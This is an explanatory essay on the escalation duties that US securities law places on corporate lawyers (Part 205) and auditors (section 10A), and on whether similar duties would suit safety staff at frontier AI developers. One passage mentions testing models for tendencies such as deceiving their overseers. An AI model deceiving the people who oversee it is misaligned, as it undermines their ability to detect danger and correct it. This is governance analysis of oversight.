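# Up-the-ladder reporting duties of lawyers and auditors as a model for AI lab safety staff

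## What an escalation duty is and why lawyers and auditors have one

An escalation duty is an obligation to take a concern to successively higher levels of an organisation until it gets an adequate answer. Someone under this duty who raises a concern once, hears nothing and lets it drop has broken the rules. US securities law has imposed such a duty on the outside auditors of public companies since 1995 and on the lawyers who represent those companies since 2003. It is an open question in AI governance whether the law should also oblige a safety researcher who finds a serious danger to take it to the company's board of directors.

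Frontier developers are the few companies that use the most computing power to train AI models. Their safety staff test models for danger, build safeguards or advise on whether a model is safe to use or release. Whether the lawyer's or the auditor's duty would suit these staff depends first on what such a duty is and why Congress gave it to those two professions rather than to, say, every employee who handles a company's accounts.

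### A duty, a right, a channel and a company's own obligation

Suppose a researcher tests a model a week before release and finds that it gives usable help with making a biological weapon, but her manager tells her the release will go ahead. Four legal arrangements might affect what she does next, and people often confuse them.

A duty to report binds the researcher, so if she stays silent, she has done wrong and some authority can penalise her. A right to report without punishment binds her employer instead. She may choose whether to speak, and if she does, the company may not dismiss or demote her for it. Lawyers call a report with this protection a protected disclosure, and California and Illinois already give some safety staff such a right. A channel is somewhere to take the finding, such as a hotline, a named officer or a committee of directors, and even a good one may go unused. The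 company's own duty to report requires the developer to tell a regulator about certain incidents. No individual researcher breaks that duty by staying silent, though the company will struggle to meet it if the finding never leaves her team.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after a run of accounting frauds. The Act orders the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, to impose a reporting duty on companies' lawyers. It also protects employees of public companies who report fraud. It requires each company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor, to set up a way of receiving complaints, and it requires the company to disclose important changes in its finances. Under the Act, a bookkeeper at a public company therefore has protection for reporting fraud and a way to submit complaints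 but, unlike the company's lawyer, has no duty to report.

Before 2002, the model ethics rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national body, allowed a company's lawyer to take evidence of illegality to the board but did not require it. Koniak (2003), in *Corporate Fraud*, argued that a rule that leaves action to the lawyer's discretion restrains nobody. Whistleblower rights have a different weakness. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, points out that whistleblower protection is strongest where the report helps shareholders, as with securities fraud or embezzlement. An employee worried about harm to the general public may have less protection.

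### Reporting up, reporting out, noisy withdrawal and gatekeepers

The legal literature uses the terms "reporting up", "reporting out" and "noisy withdrawal". Suppose a bartender notices that a colleague is serving alcohol to children. If she tells the manager and, when the manager does nothing, the owner, she is reporting up, because the matter stays inside the business. If she tells the licensing authority, she is reporting out. If she resigns and informs the authority of her resignation without giving reasons, leaving officials to draw their own conclusion, she is making a noisy withdrawal. A lawyer's noisy withdrawal can also include disowning documents she earlier filed with the regulator.

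People who accept one of these duties often reject another. Cramton, Cohen and Koniak (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley*, treat them as separate, with separate histories. They recount how bar associations and law firms, after losing the argument in Congress over reporting up, sent the SEC many letters opposing any form of reporting out, including noisy withdrawal.

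In a lecture, Boatright (2007) used "gatekeepers" for third parties whose cooperation is essential and who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate. His examples include accountants, lawyers, physicians, gun dealers and bartenders. A drunk customer, for instance, cannot have another drink unless the bartender pours it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, had earlier asked when the law should impose liability on people who were neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might have been able to stop it.

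An escalation duty draws on both a whistleblower's ability to reveal something and a gatekeeper's ability to refuse to go along with it. The report gives information to people who may not have it, and the directors have more reason to listen if the person reporting could also decline to sign.

### From Enron to section 307

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt from investors. One of its methods, which involved lawyers and auditors, was to disguise loans as commodity trades. A bank would set up a shell entity and pay it for a commodity to be delivered later. The entity would pass the money to Enron as payment for the same commodity, and Enron would agree to buy the commodity back from the bank at a higher price. The commodity had to change hands only on paper. Enron got its cash, and the bank would get the cash back with a margin that looked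 like interest, but Enron booked the arrangement as trading.

Lawyers were involved at several points in that circle. Bank employees told a Senate subcommittee under oath that lawyers had assured them the deals were legitimate, and Citigroup's witnesses cited two legal opinions, one from the bank's own lawyers and one from Enron's. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, wanted two opinions from Enron's outside counsel before it would accept the accounting for some other transactions. Koniak, who assembled this evidence, was a committed party to the argument, and she concluded that many of the deals were fraudulent and that lawyers made them possible. A federal judge was more cautious, and in December 2002 let investors' claims against one of Enron's law firms go ahead but dismissed their claims against another. But sworn testimony and the bankruptcy examiner's report support the point that the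 deals needed lawyers' approval, whether or not Koniak's conclusion is right.

In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee treated the company as a model case of gatekeeper failure, in which auditors, analysts, attorneys and others who stake their reputations on vouching for information had vouched for information that was wrong. He considered Enron too peculiar to prove by itself that American corporate governance had failed. Another accounting fraud followed in the summer of 2002, at the telecommunications company WorldCom. According to a senator's figures in the Congressional Record (2002) for 15 July, WorldCom's shares had fallen from $54 to 3 cents, and the company stock in its employees' retirement plans had fallen in value from $1.1 billion to $20 million.

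Most of the public anger fell on executives and accountants, but a few academics had been asking about lawyers for years. Testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in February, Koniak (2002) repeated a question that a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, had asked twelve years earlier about the fraud at Lincoln Savings and Loan, which was where the accountants and attorneys had been. In a 1981 disciplinary case, the SEC had announced that a lawyer whose client persistently failed to make proper disclosures must take prompt steps to end the failure, which might include going directly to the board. The bar objected strongly. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) maintains that the agency never amended that interpretation, but also records that by 1988 it generally disciplined lawyers only where a court or agency had already found a violation. Koniak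 says the SEC gave up, which seems a fair account of what happened in practice.

In 1995, Congress gave auditors a reporting duty that can end with a notice to the SEC. Richard Painter, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argued in a 1996 article that lawyers should have a similar duty (Halper, Mills and colleagues, 2022, *SEC Commissioner Signals Need To Fulfill Mandate Of Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). He proposed a version to the ABA in 1998, which the ABA turned down, according to Newswise's *Lawyers Campaign Pays Off in New Rules to Fight Corporate Misdeeds*. Congress eventually took up his proposal, which modeled the lawyer's duty on the auditor's.

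On 7 March 2002, after Enron's collapse, forty law professors, including Susan Koniak, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt. They asked for a rule requiring a lawyer to tell the board if the lawyer knew that the company was breaking the securities laws and that management had heard of the violation but not promptly corrected it. The SEC's general counsel replied three weeks later that a change of this size should come from Congress.

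John Edwards, a senator from North Carolina who had practised law for twenty years, took up the invitation. In a letter of 18 June, reproduced in that day's Congressional Record (2002), he asked Pitt whether the SEC would act and, if not, whether Pitt would help draft a law. Three weeks later he had received no reply. On 10 July he offered an amendment to the accounting bill then before the Senate, together with Mike Enzi, an accountant, and Jon Corzine, a former corporate executive. Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill had addressed lawyers' conduct. The Senate adopted the amendment by 97 votes to 0, hours before it passed the whole bill on 15 July. The ABA urged the House and Senate negotiators to remove the amendment, but they kept it. President Bush signed the Act on 30 July.

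The amendment became section 307, which gave the SEC 180 days to write rules requiring lawyers to report evidence of material violations, meaning those a reasonable investor would want to know about. A lawyer must first report to the company's chief legal counsel or chief executive. If that person does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The SEC's rules are known as Part 205. Cramton and colleagues write that even careful observers had not expected Congress to include lawyers.

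### Why lawyers and auditors

The senators' first argument for the amendment was that lawyers can see what a company is doing. "They are there and they can see what is happening," Edwards told the Senate on 10 July (Congressional Record, 2002). Corzine, speaking from his years in business, said that executives and accountants took lawyers' advice on almost every transaction. Auditors can also see what a company is doing, because their job is to examine the books. Both professions have the training to recognise a violation.

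The company also needs lawyers and auditors. A public company cannot file its annual accounts without an independent accountant's certificate, and according to Koniak, lawyers approve every major deal before it goes forward and review every securities document before it reaches the SEC. A lawyer or auditor who refuses can therefore delay a deal or filing. This leverage is weaker if the company can replace them, and Koniak notes that a lawyer who turns down dishonest work may lose the fee to another firm.

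Finally, lawyers and accountants need a state licence to practise, and they can lose it. The SEC can also censure them, suspend them or permanently bar them from practising before it. These penalties make a duty enforceable, although corporate lawyers had faced little threat of them. Koniak, after years of research, knew of no case in which a state bar authority had successfully challenged the conduct of a major corporate or securities lawyer. Enzi usually preferred to let the states regulate professions, but he said he supported a federal rule because they had failed to regulate these lawyers.

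Edwards gave a social explanation for why lawyers needed an order to do what their position already allowed. A company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company and, through it, to the shareholders, but she owes her appointment to the chief executive, has lunch with them and returns their calls. Over time she may come to think of the chief executive as her client. A duty to go to the board corrects this mistake by sending her to the people who represent the shareholders.

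Keeping reports inside the company also let the sponsors answer the objection that reporting would betray a client's confidences. They said that the client is the company, so a report that goes no further than the company's own board does not betray its confidences. Paul Sarbanes, who was managing the bill, had Edwards confirm on the Senate floor that the amendment required no report to anyone outside the company.

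### What safety staff do, and which of these features they share

Some safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who oversee them. Others build safeguards, such as filtering out certain answers, monitoring for misuse, and training models to refuse. A smaller number advise management on whether the results are good enough to release the model. One person may do all three kinds of work.

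Safety staff see much that people outside the company can't. A customer or an independent researcher can usually use only the finished product, with its safeguards on, and must otherwise rely on what the company publishes. Safety staff work with the model before the safeguards are in place, and sometimes with models that the company uses internally and never sells. They know which tests the team ran and which it cut short because the launch date was close. They also know how much people argued over whether to count a result as bad, which seldom appears in published summaries.

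Safety staff therefore have the first feature, access to the facts, perhaps more fully than lawyers do. But a tester may see one alarming result without seeing the rest of the evidence. A safety researcher is also often judging how likely a model is to cause harm, something competent colleagues can disagree about, whereas a securities lawyer compares conduct with a body of law.

Safety staff share the second feature in part. A developer needs them as a group to run its tests and carry out its frontier AI framework, the document in which it states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. But it does not need any particular researcher. If one refuses a task, a manager can give it to someone else, and a model can go on sale without an individual researcher's signature unless the company has chosen to require one.

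AI safety researchers lack the third feature, because no state licenses them and no professional body admits them, hears complaints against them or can strike them off. A researcher who kept quiet about a danger might lose her job or reputation, but nobody could bar her from the field. The closest comparison is with an in-house lawyer, who also depends on a salary from the organisation she may have to report. But the lawyer's licence comes from the state, which can withdraw it whatever her employer thinks of her.

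## How a company's lawyer must report wrongdoing

Part 205, the SEC rules that carry out section 307, took effect on 5 August 2003. The rules are only a few pages long, but a lawyer must work through several definitions to determine whether she has to report something.

Suppose an in-house lawyer at a listed software company is helping to prepare its quarterly report. While checking the sales figures against the contracts, she finds a side letter that allows the company's largest customer to return everything it bought. If the letter is genuine, the company has counted revenue that it may have to give back, and the report will mislead investors.

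### Which lawyers the rules cover

Part 205 binds lawyers who are "appearing and practicing before the Commission" on behalf of an issuer, which is a company whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it. The SEC defines the phrase broadly. It covers a lawyer who deals with the agency for the company, represents the company in an investigation, gives advice on US securities law about a document she has notice will go to the agency, or advises on whether the company must file something. The rules apply equally to in-house and outside lawyers. They cover the lawyer with the side letter because she is advising on the quarterly report.

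Lawyers disagreed about how broad the definition should be. The ABA told the SEC that the first draft would cover people with only a marginal part in a filing, and wanted to limit the duty to those with significant responsibility for securities compliance. A group of 50 academics, including Koniak, replied that managers would then keep lawyers' signatures off filings to avoid reports. The final version lies between the two positions. According to the SEC, the rules don't cover a lawyer who drafts a contract without notice that the company will file it, even if the contract later becomes an exhibit. They also don't cover an employee who has a law licence but does a non-legal job. A foreign lawyer can avoid coverage by not advising on US law, or by consulting American counsel whenever the work touches an SEC filing.

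For every lawyer it covers, Part 205 confirms that the client is the company, not its officers.

### What counts as evidence

A lawyer must report on becoming aware of "evidence of a material violation". A material violation may be a breach of securities law, a breach of the duties that directors and officers owe to the company, or a similar violation of US federal or state law. Most of the difficulty is in how section 205.2(e) defines "evidence of a material violation".

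A lawyer must report only if the evidence is credible and makes it "unreasonable, under the circumstances, for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a material violation is reasonably likely to have occurred, to be going on or to be about to occur. The lawyer who found the side letter therefore has no duty to report it if a prudent and competent securities lawyer could reasonably read it and remain unconvinced.

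Competent lawyers would only have to conclude that a violation is "reasonably likely," which the SEC explained means more than a mere possibility but not necessarily more likely than not. A lawyer might therefore have to report a violation that she thinks probably did not happen. If the side letter bears the sales director's signature and the accounts ignore it, every competent lawyer would see a real chance of a violation, even if an innocent explanation might still emerge. But competent lawyers could reasonably dismiss an unsigned draft in an old folder.

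The circumstances include the lawyer's experience, the time she had, how well she knows the company and whether she could consult colleagues. She need not pass on gossip, but the test does not depend on what she personally believed. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted a duty that arose only when a lawyer actually believed or knew that a violation had occurred. The SEC thought that was too strict a standard for a report that stays inside the company. Painter, whose proposal had led to section 307, suggested that a lawyer should report a possible violation to the chief legal officer and a likely one to the board, and make a noisy withdrawal if a violation was nearly certain.

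The SEC's wording still gives a good deal of protection to a lawyer who stays silent. To discipline her, the agency would have to show that no prudent and competent lawyer could reasonably have failed to see the problem, which is harder than showing that a reasonable lawyer would have seen it.

### From the chief legal officer to the board

Once she has such evidence, the lawyer must report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, and may also report it to the chief executive. She can do this in person, by telephone or in writing, and she does not have to investigate first. The SEC reasoned when it proposed the rules that many lawyers lack the experience, records or access to staff they would need to investigate, whereas the chief legal officer usually has them.

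The chief legal officer must then arrange whatever inquiry he reasonably thinks appropriate. If he determines there is no violation, he must tell the lawyer and explain why. Unless he reasonably believes there is no violation, he must take all reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately, and tell the lawyer what it has done. The first draft would have required him to "ensure" an appropriate response, but companies pointed out that he often cannot discipline staff outside his own department or publish a correction without other executives' agreement.

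The lawyer who reported has to judge the answer. Under the SEC's definition, a response is appropriate if it leads her reasonably to believe one of these things:

- No material violation has occurred, is going on or is about to occur.
- The company has taken suitable steps to stop, prevent or remedy the violation and to make a repetition less likely.
- With the directors' consent, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence, and has either substantially carried out that lawyer's recommendations or received advice that he can properly put forward a "colorable" defence.

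In the example, the chief legal officer might show the lawyer that the customer cancelled the side letter before the quarter ended, or the company might correct its revenue and discipline the sales director. An email telling her not to worry would not be enough. Several commenters wanted to let lawyers rely entirely on the chief legal officer's word, but the SEC refused because he could then dismiss any report with one sentence. The lawyer should consider how strong the evidence is, how serious the violation appears and how thoroughly the company investigated it. She may still rely on other people's findings where a reasonable lawyer would.

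The provision for a colorable defence is more generous to the company. A colorable defence is one a lawyer can properly argue, even if it is unlikely to succeed. It must have a basis in the facts and either in existing law or in a good-faith case for changing it. A company can therefore respond appropriately to a report without accepting that anything went wrong. The SEC wanted to protect a company's right to defend itself in an investigation or in court, but it added that no company may use a lawyer to conceal a continuing violation. It required the directors' consent so that a chief legal officer could not end the matter by hiring someone to run a weak defence. This requirement also means that the directors will have heard of the problem.

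If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the evidence to the audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, she must go to another committee made up solely of directors the company does not employ, or to the full board if there is no such committee. The fixed order is meant to keep two lawyers who each hold part of the evidence from taking it to different committees, neither of which may see how serious it is. What counts as a reasonable time depends on the case. If the misleading report is due at the SEC the next morning, waiting an afternoon for the chief legal officer to respond could be too long.

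A lawyer who reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile may go straight to the directors. The SEC had in mind officers who seem to be involved in the wrongdoing and might use the warning to destroy evidence. Bypassing the officers is optional, so a lawyer who reports to one she suspects still meets her first obligation.

If the directors' response is also inadequate, she must explain why she thinks so, though not necessarily in writing, to the officers and directors who received her report. The SEC originally proposed requiring lawyers to document their reports and the responses, partly for their own protection. It cited a lawyer at a law firm who resigned over a company's disclosures and recorded his reasons. A court later dismissed him from a lawsuit because his notes showed that he had taken no part in the fraud. Almost all the commenters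 opposed the requirement. They said managers would be less frank with a lawyer who was making a record, and in-house lawyers warned that plaintiffs would find in the files a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence". The SEC dropped the requirement, expecting prudent lawyers to consider putting their advice in writing anyway. A lawyer who keeps records may use them to defend herself if anyone questions whether she followed the rules.

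Part 205 requires nothing more of her after that explanation. If the directors listen to her, do nothing and publish the misleading figures, she has still complied. Other professional rules forbid her to assist a fraud, so she may have to stop working on the quarterly report or resign, but Part 205 does not require her to tell anyone outside the company.

The company might also dismiss her before she reaches the directors. A lawyer who reasonably believes that she lost her job for reporting may tell the board or any of its committees. The SEC added this provision so that a chief legal officer could not keep a report from the directors by firing the person who made it. To get her job back, she would have to turn to the law that protects whistleblowers.

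### The optional compliance committee

A company can replace most of this ladder with a qualified legal compliance committee. The committee needs at least one member of the audit committee, at least two other directors whom the company does not employ, and written procedures for handling reports confidentially. An existing audit committee can serve as this committee if it meets these conditions. The board must set up the committee before the lawyer makes a report, because otherwise the company could appoint friendly members after learning what the lawyer had found.

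A lawyer who reports to this committee does not have to judge whether the company responded properly or take the matter to anyone else. The committee decides whether to investigate, recommends a response by majority vote, and informs the board, the chief executive and the chief legal officer of the results. The chief legal officer can also pass a report to the committee instead of running his own inquiry, as long as he tells the lawyer.

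The SEC thought this would particularly help junior lawyers, who are often the first to come across evidence and may be reluctant to judge their superiors' answers. Directors with the power to order an investigation and hire experts make that judgement instead. But this also removes a check in the ordinary procedure, which requires a lawyer who knows the evidence to decide whether the response makes sense. After a report to the committee, nobody outside the company's leadership has to decide that.

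The committee's duties also became weaker between the proposal and the final rules. In the 2002 draft, it could direct the company to act, and if the company refused, each member would have been individually responsible for notifying the SEC. Companies objected that a committee should not be able to compel the board that had created it. Under the final rules, the committee can only recommend action, and it may notify the SEC but is not required to in every case. A majority could find that the company had broken the law, see it ignore their recommendation, and vote not to notify the SEC.

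### Junior lawyers, supervisors and penalties

Following orders does not excuse a junior lawyer, but she can meet her duty by reporting the evidence to the lawyer supervising her on the matter, who then becomes responsible for taking it further. If she reasonably believes that the supervisor has failed to do so, she may report it further up the ladder herself, though she does not have to. The SEC declined to exempt junior lawyers altogether because they do much of the work and are at least as likely as their supervisors to find the evidence.

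A lawyer who works directly under the chief legal officer does not get this relief. A deputy general counsel who reports the side letter to her boss and receives a poor answer has to go to the directors. Without that exception, the department's most senior lawyers would have no further duty after reporting to the chief legal officer, the officer whose response they are best placed to judge.

Only the SEC can enforce Part 205, so the force of the rules depends on how willing it is to do so. It can censure or bar a lawyer and seek the same civil penalties as for other breaches of securities law, but it has seldom used these powers against lawyers who failed to report. Nobody else, including shareholders, can sue a lawyer, a law firm or the company for breaking the rules, or ask a court to order a lawyer to report. The SEC added this protection from private suits after the legal profession asked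 for it.

### How the profession's own rule differs

Part 205 sets a minimum, and lawyers must also follow the conduct rules of the states where they practise. Most states base these on the ABA's model rules. In August 2003 the ABA revised Model Rule 1.13, which covers lawyers for organisations, to make reporting wrongdoing to higher authority the normal course instead of an option.

| | Part 205 | ABA Model Rule 1.13 |
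|---|---|---|
| Lawyers covered | Those appearing and practising before the SEC for an issuer | Any lawyer for any organisation |
| What starts the duty | Credible evidence that makes it unreasonable not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely | Actual knowledge that someone in the organisation is acting, or intends to act, unlawfully |
| How serious the matter must be | A material violation | A violation likely to cause substantial injury to the organisation |
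| What the lawyer must do | Report to the chief legal officer, then to the directors if the response is inadequate | Act in the "best interest of the organization", which means going to higher authority unless she reasonably believes this is unnecessary |
| Reporting out | May tell the SEC in order to prevent or repair certain harms | Under 1.13(c), may reveal confidences if the highest authority fails to address a clear violation and substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain |
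| Who enforces it | The SEC | State disciplinary authorities |

The lawyer with the side letter might have a duty under Part 205 but not yet under the Model Rule, which requires actual knowledge. She has evidence, but she may not know whether the letter is genuine or whether the sales director meant to deceive anyone. The knowledge requirement gives a lawyer some reason to avoid asking further questions, although a disciplinary authority can infer knowledge from the circumstances. The Model Rule's "best interest" test also gives her more discretion. She might conclude that the sales director has understood the problem and will correct it, and that the organisation does not need her to report it to anyone more senior.

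The Model Rule is broader in scope than Part 205, covering lawyers for private companies, charities and partnerships, and violations of any kind of law. Part 205 generally does not apply to lawyers for a private company until the company files to sell securities to the public, so lawyers at a privately held AI developer would usually be subject to their state's version of Rule 1.13 instead.

The state versions differ most on whether a lawyer may report outside the organisation. California's rule has the lawyer report up the organisation in much the same way, but forbids her to reveal the client's confidences outside it while doing so. The District of Columbia has not adopted the permission in 1.13(c). In late 2002, commenters on the SEC's proposed rules complained that the District's confidentiality rules barred disclosures that the proposal would allow.

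The SEC holds that Part 205 prevails over a conflicting state rule, that states may impose stricter duties, and that no state may discipline a lawyer under an inconsistent standard if she complied with Part 205 in good faith. The New York City bar association replied that nothing in section 307 authorised the agency to override state law. The dispute matters less to lawyers because Part 205 permits them to go to the SEC but never requires it, so a cautious California lawyer can obey both sets of rules by staying silent outside the company.

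William Simon, a law professor who writes on legal ethics, argues that the profession is attached to silence because lawyers accept that their client is the organisation but treat the managers who instruct them as if they were the organisation. Edwards had made a similar point in the Senate about chief executives, but Simon applied it to the board as well. In comments summarised by the SEC, he considered a lawyer who reasonably believes that a company's agents are engaged in serious illegality and that the company has failed to remedy it. If an officer, or even the board, tells that lawyer to keep quiet, the company cannot be taken to have authorised the instruction. On this view the lawyer does not betray the company by going to the regulator, because the company's interest in confidentiality does not extend to hiding its managers' crimes.

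A company can act only through people, and the law normally treats the board's decision as the company's. Simon's argument works well when directors are protecting themselves, but when they honestly disagree with the lawyer about whether anything illegal has happened, it lets her judgement of the company's interest override that of the people the shareholders elected.

### The proposals for noisy withdrawal

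The ABA accepted a limited way for lawyers to signal trouble to outsiders long before Enron. Its 1983 commentary on the confidentiality rule said that a lawyer could give notice of her withdrawal and disown documents she had prepared. The ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 92-366, from 1992, said that a lawyer must withdraw if her work would otherwise assist a client's continuing fraud. It said she could also disavow earlier work to stop the client from using it in the fraud, even if this let people guess the client's secret. This was a compromise between leaving quietly, which might help the fraud continue, and disclosing everything.

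In November 2002 the SEC proposed turning this permission into a duty if the directors had failed to respond properly. The threshold was higher than for reporting up. The lawyer would have to reasonably believe that a material violation was going on or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors.

An outside lawyer would then have had to withdraw at once from representing the company, citing only "professional considerations", and tell the SEC in writing within one business day that she had withdrawn for that reason. She would also have had to promptly disown anything she had helped prepare for the SEC that she reasonably believed was or might be false or misleading. She would not have had to describe the violation, but the SEC expected its staff would almost certainly start asking questions.

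An in-house lawyer would not have had to resign, because the SEC thought it unreasonably harsh to make her give up her whole livelihood when an outside lawyer would lose only one client. But if she had helped to prepare a misleading filing, she would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that she intended to disown it, and then do so. If she had not helped to prepare one, she would have had no duty to notify anyone. If the violation was over and had no continuing effect, both kinds of lawyer would have been allowed, but not required, to take these steps. A lawyer who had reported to the compliance committee would have been exempt.

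The proposal also required a company's chief legal officer to tell the next lawyer why the last one had left, so that the company could not just find a replacement who would ask fewer questions. The SEC expected noisy withdrawals to be rare because the threat of one would make directors act. In estimating the paperwork, it assumed about ten disclosures a year among some 18,200 companies.

More commenters opposed noisy withdrawal than supported it. Some said the SEC lacked the authority to require it, citing what legislators had said about section 307. Foreign lawyers said they would have to break their own countries' laws. The ABA's main objection concerned candour. It warned of "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship", and others predicted that executives would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something reportable. If that happened, the company would lose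 advice that might have kept it within the law, and the lawyer would never find the evidence that was supposed to start the reporting process.

Cramton, Cohen and Koniak disagreed. In comments to the SEC, Koniak and fellow academics argued that reporting up had to be backed by noisy withdrawal, because otherwise nothing would happen when a company refused to put things right. Supporters of letting lawyers disclose fraud also answered the concern about candour by pointing out that at least four-fifths of the states already permitted or required lawyers to disclose a client's continuing fraud. The SEC said it had seen no evidence that these rules had damaged relations between lawyers and clients.

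That answer defends a permission to disclose better than it defends a duty. Most of those states left the choice to the lawyer, and an executive may reasonably expect a lawyer who values his business not to disclose. The few states that required disclosure are a better comparison. New Jersey and Wisconsin obliged lawyers to reveal confidences to prevent certain frauds likely to cause substantial financial injury, and Florida obliged them to do so to prevent any crime. The SEC mentioned these rules, but neither it nor the opponents offered a study of how clients behaved under them. Noisy withdrawal could reduce candour only so far, since a dishonest executive already had reason to fear a lawyer who must go to the board.

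In January 2003, when it adopted the reporting-up rules, the SEC put off a decision on noisy withdrawal and proposed an alternative. An outside lawyer would still have had to withdraw but would have notified only the company. An in-house lawyer would have had to stop working on anything connected with the violation and tell the company in writing that its response was inadequate. The company would then have had two business days to disclose the lawyer's notice in a public filing. If it did not, the lawyer could have informed the SEC but would not have had to. The alternative also required stronger grounds, since the lawyer would have had to conclude that there was substantial evidence of a continuing or imminent violation.

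The SEC hoped that this alternative would ease worries about legal privilege and foreign law, because the company rather than the lawyer would disclose the withdrawal. Investors would also have learned of it directly, which addressed one commenter's complaint that a notice sent only to the SEC would do little to warn them. But the alternative did little to address the objection about candour. An executive who feared that a lawyer's departure would become public within two days would have just as much reason to leave her out of the meeting. The SEC also asked whether a company should be able to stay silent if a committee of independent directors found that the lawyer had acted unreasonably. That would have let the board whose response had caused her to leave decide whether to disclose her departure.

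The SEC adopted neither version. The opening section of the SEC's Part 205, *Purpose and scope* (2003), still had its original wording in February 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing the rules in 2025 or 2026.

### What a lawyer may tell the SEC

Section 205.3(d)(2) permits a lawyer to reveal confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent, as far as she reasonably believes necessary, for any of three purposes. The first is to prevent a material violation that would probably cause the company or its investors substantial financial injury. The second is to stop the company from committing or procuring perjury, or from deceiving the SEC, in an investigation or proceeding before it. The third is to repair the consequences of a material violation that caused or may cause such injury, if the company used her services to further it.

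The lawyer with the side letter could therefore send it to the SEC before the company published its figures, if she reasonably believed this was necessary to prevent serious losses. Part 205 does not require her to wait for the board's answer, but it would be hard to show that disclosure was necessary if she had not tried the company first. The permission is broader than noisy withdrawal in that she can give the SEC the facts instead of hinting at them, but she is not required to disclose them.

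Only financial injuries to the company or its investors count. A lawyer who learned that a product was likely to kill people would have to consult her state's confidentiality rule to find out whether she could disclose the danger. The ABA's model version, Rule 1.6, permits but does not require her to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

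## How an auditor must report, and what independence requires

Auditors have had to report clients to the SEC since 1995, a duty that lawyers persuaded the SEC not to impose on lawyers. If a company's directors fail to correct a serious illegal act, the company or its auditor must tell the SEC within two business days.

### Section 10A, step by step

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (*§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code) imposes this duty on the accounting firm that audits an issuer, not on the individual accountants who do the work. Suppose the firm auditing the software company finds the customer's side letter.

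The firm must act once it has information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". An illegal act is one that breaks any law or binding regulation, even if its effect on the accounts seems small. The threshold for acting is lower than the lawyer's, so an auditor who found only an unsigned draft of the side letter would probably have to look into it.

The firm must then determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it might affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unlike a lawyer, who can pass on evidence without investigating, an auditor has to form a view. Under AS 2405, the auditing standard on illegal acts, the firm should find out what happened and, if possible, put its questions to managers senior to the people involved.

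As soon as practicable, the firm must inform the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is "clearly inconsequential". If the company has no audit committee, the full board must know. The company can end the matter here by correcting its revenue and dealing with the sales director. If it does not, the firm must report directly to the full board once it concludes that all of these are true:

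- The illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements.
- Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so.
- The firm can reasonably expect this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard audit report.

Under these conditions, most illegal acts do not reach the SEC. If a breach of safety law is too small to change the accounts, the auditor reports it only to the audit committee, however badly the committee handles it. The audit firm may still resign over the breach, but section 10A does not require it to tell the SEC why.

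If the firm delivers its report to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the firm a copy of the notice. If the firm has not received the copy by then, it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday. One paragraph of the statute seems to let the firm resign instead of reporting, but the next requires a firm that resigns to send the report anyway.

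Under SEC Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, the company's notice must name the company and the auditor, give the date of the auditor's report, and either attach the report or summarise the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The company may add its own view of the matter. The SEC keeps the notice confidential, as it does its investigative files.

The audit firm's duty to notify the SEC ends when the firm receives a copy of the company's notice, even if the company plays down the problem in its summary. A separate SEC rule closes this gap for stockbrokers by requiring an auditor who disagrees with the broker's notice to notify the SEC directly.

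Private parties cannot sue the firm over what it says in a report to the SEC under these provisions. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one, along with anyone who caused the failure. The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

Section 10A requires auditors to give the kind of outside notice that lawyers avoided, and in one respect it goes further. An auditor gives the SEC its conclusions and need not resign, whereas an outside lawyer making a noisy withdrawal would not have stated reasons. The SEC's 2003 alternative for lawyers would have given the company the first chance to disclose, as section 10A does, but it would have let the lawyer stay silent if the company did not disclose.

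The lawyers' main objection, that clients would stop confiding in them, carries less weight for auditors. A company chooses what to ask its lawyer, but it has to open its books to an auditor to get the certificate it needs. It also can't claim the same secrecy for what it shows an auditor. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to give auditors' tax papers the protection that lawyers' work receives, because an auditor is a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to investors and creditors. Section 10A shows that Congress can make notice compulsory and set workable deadlines, but it is weaker evidence that the same rule would suit a profession that depends on clients' trust.

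### What the public learns when an auditor leaves

The notice to the SEC is confidential, but a public company must announce its auditor's departure, normally within four business days. It does so on Form 8-K, the form for important events between regular reports. The SEC's investor bulletin *How to Read an 8-K* explains that a change of auditor is not always a cause for concern, because the company may have found a cheaper firm.

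To help investors tell the difference, the company must disclose warning signs from its last two financial years. These include a qualified or adverse opinion on the accounts, which means the auditor found them partly or wholly unreliable. It must also disclose if the auditor had told it that its internal controls were inadequate, that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers said, or that the audit needed widening and the auditor had not widened it.

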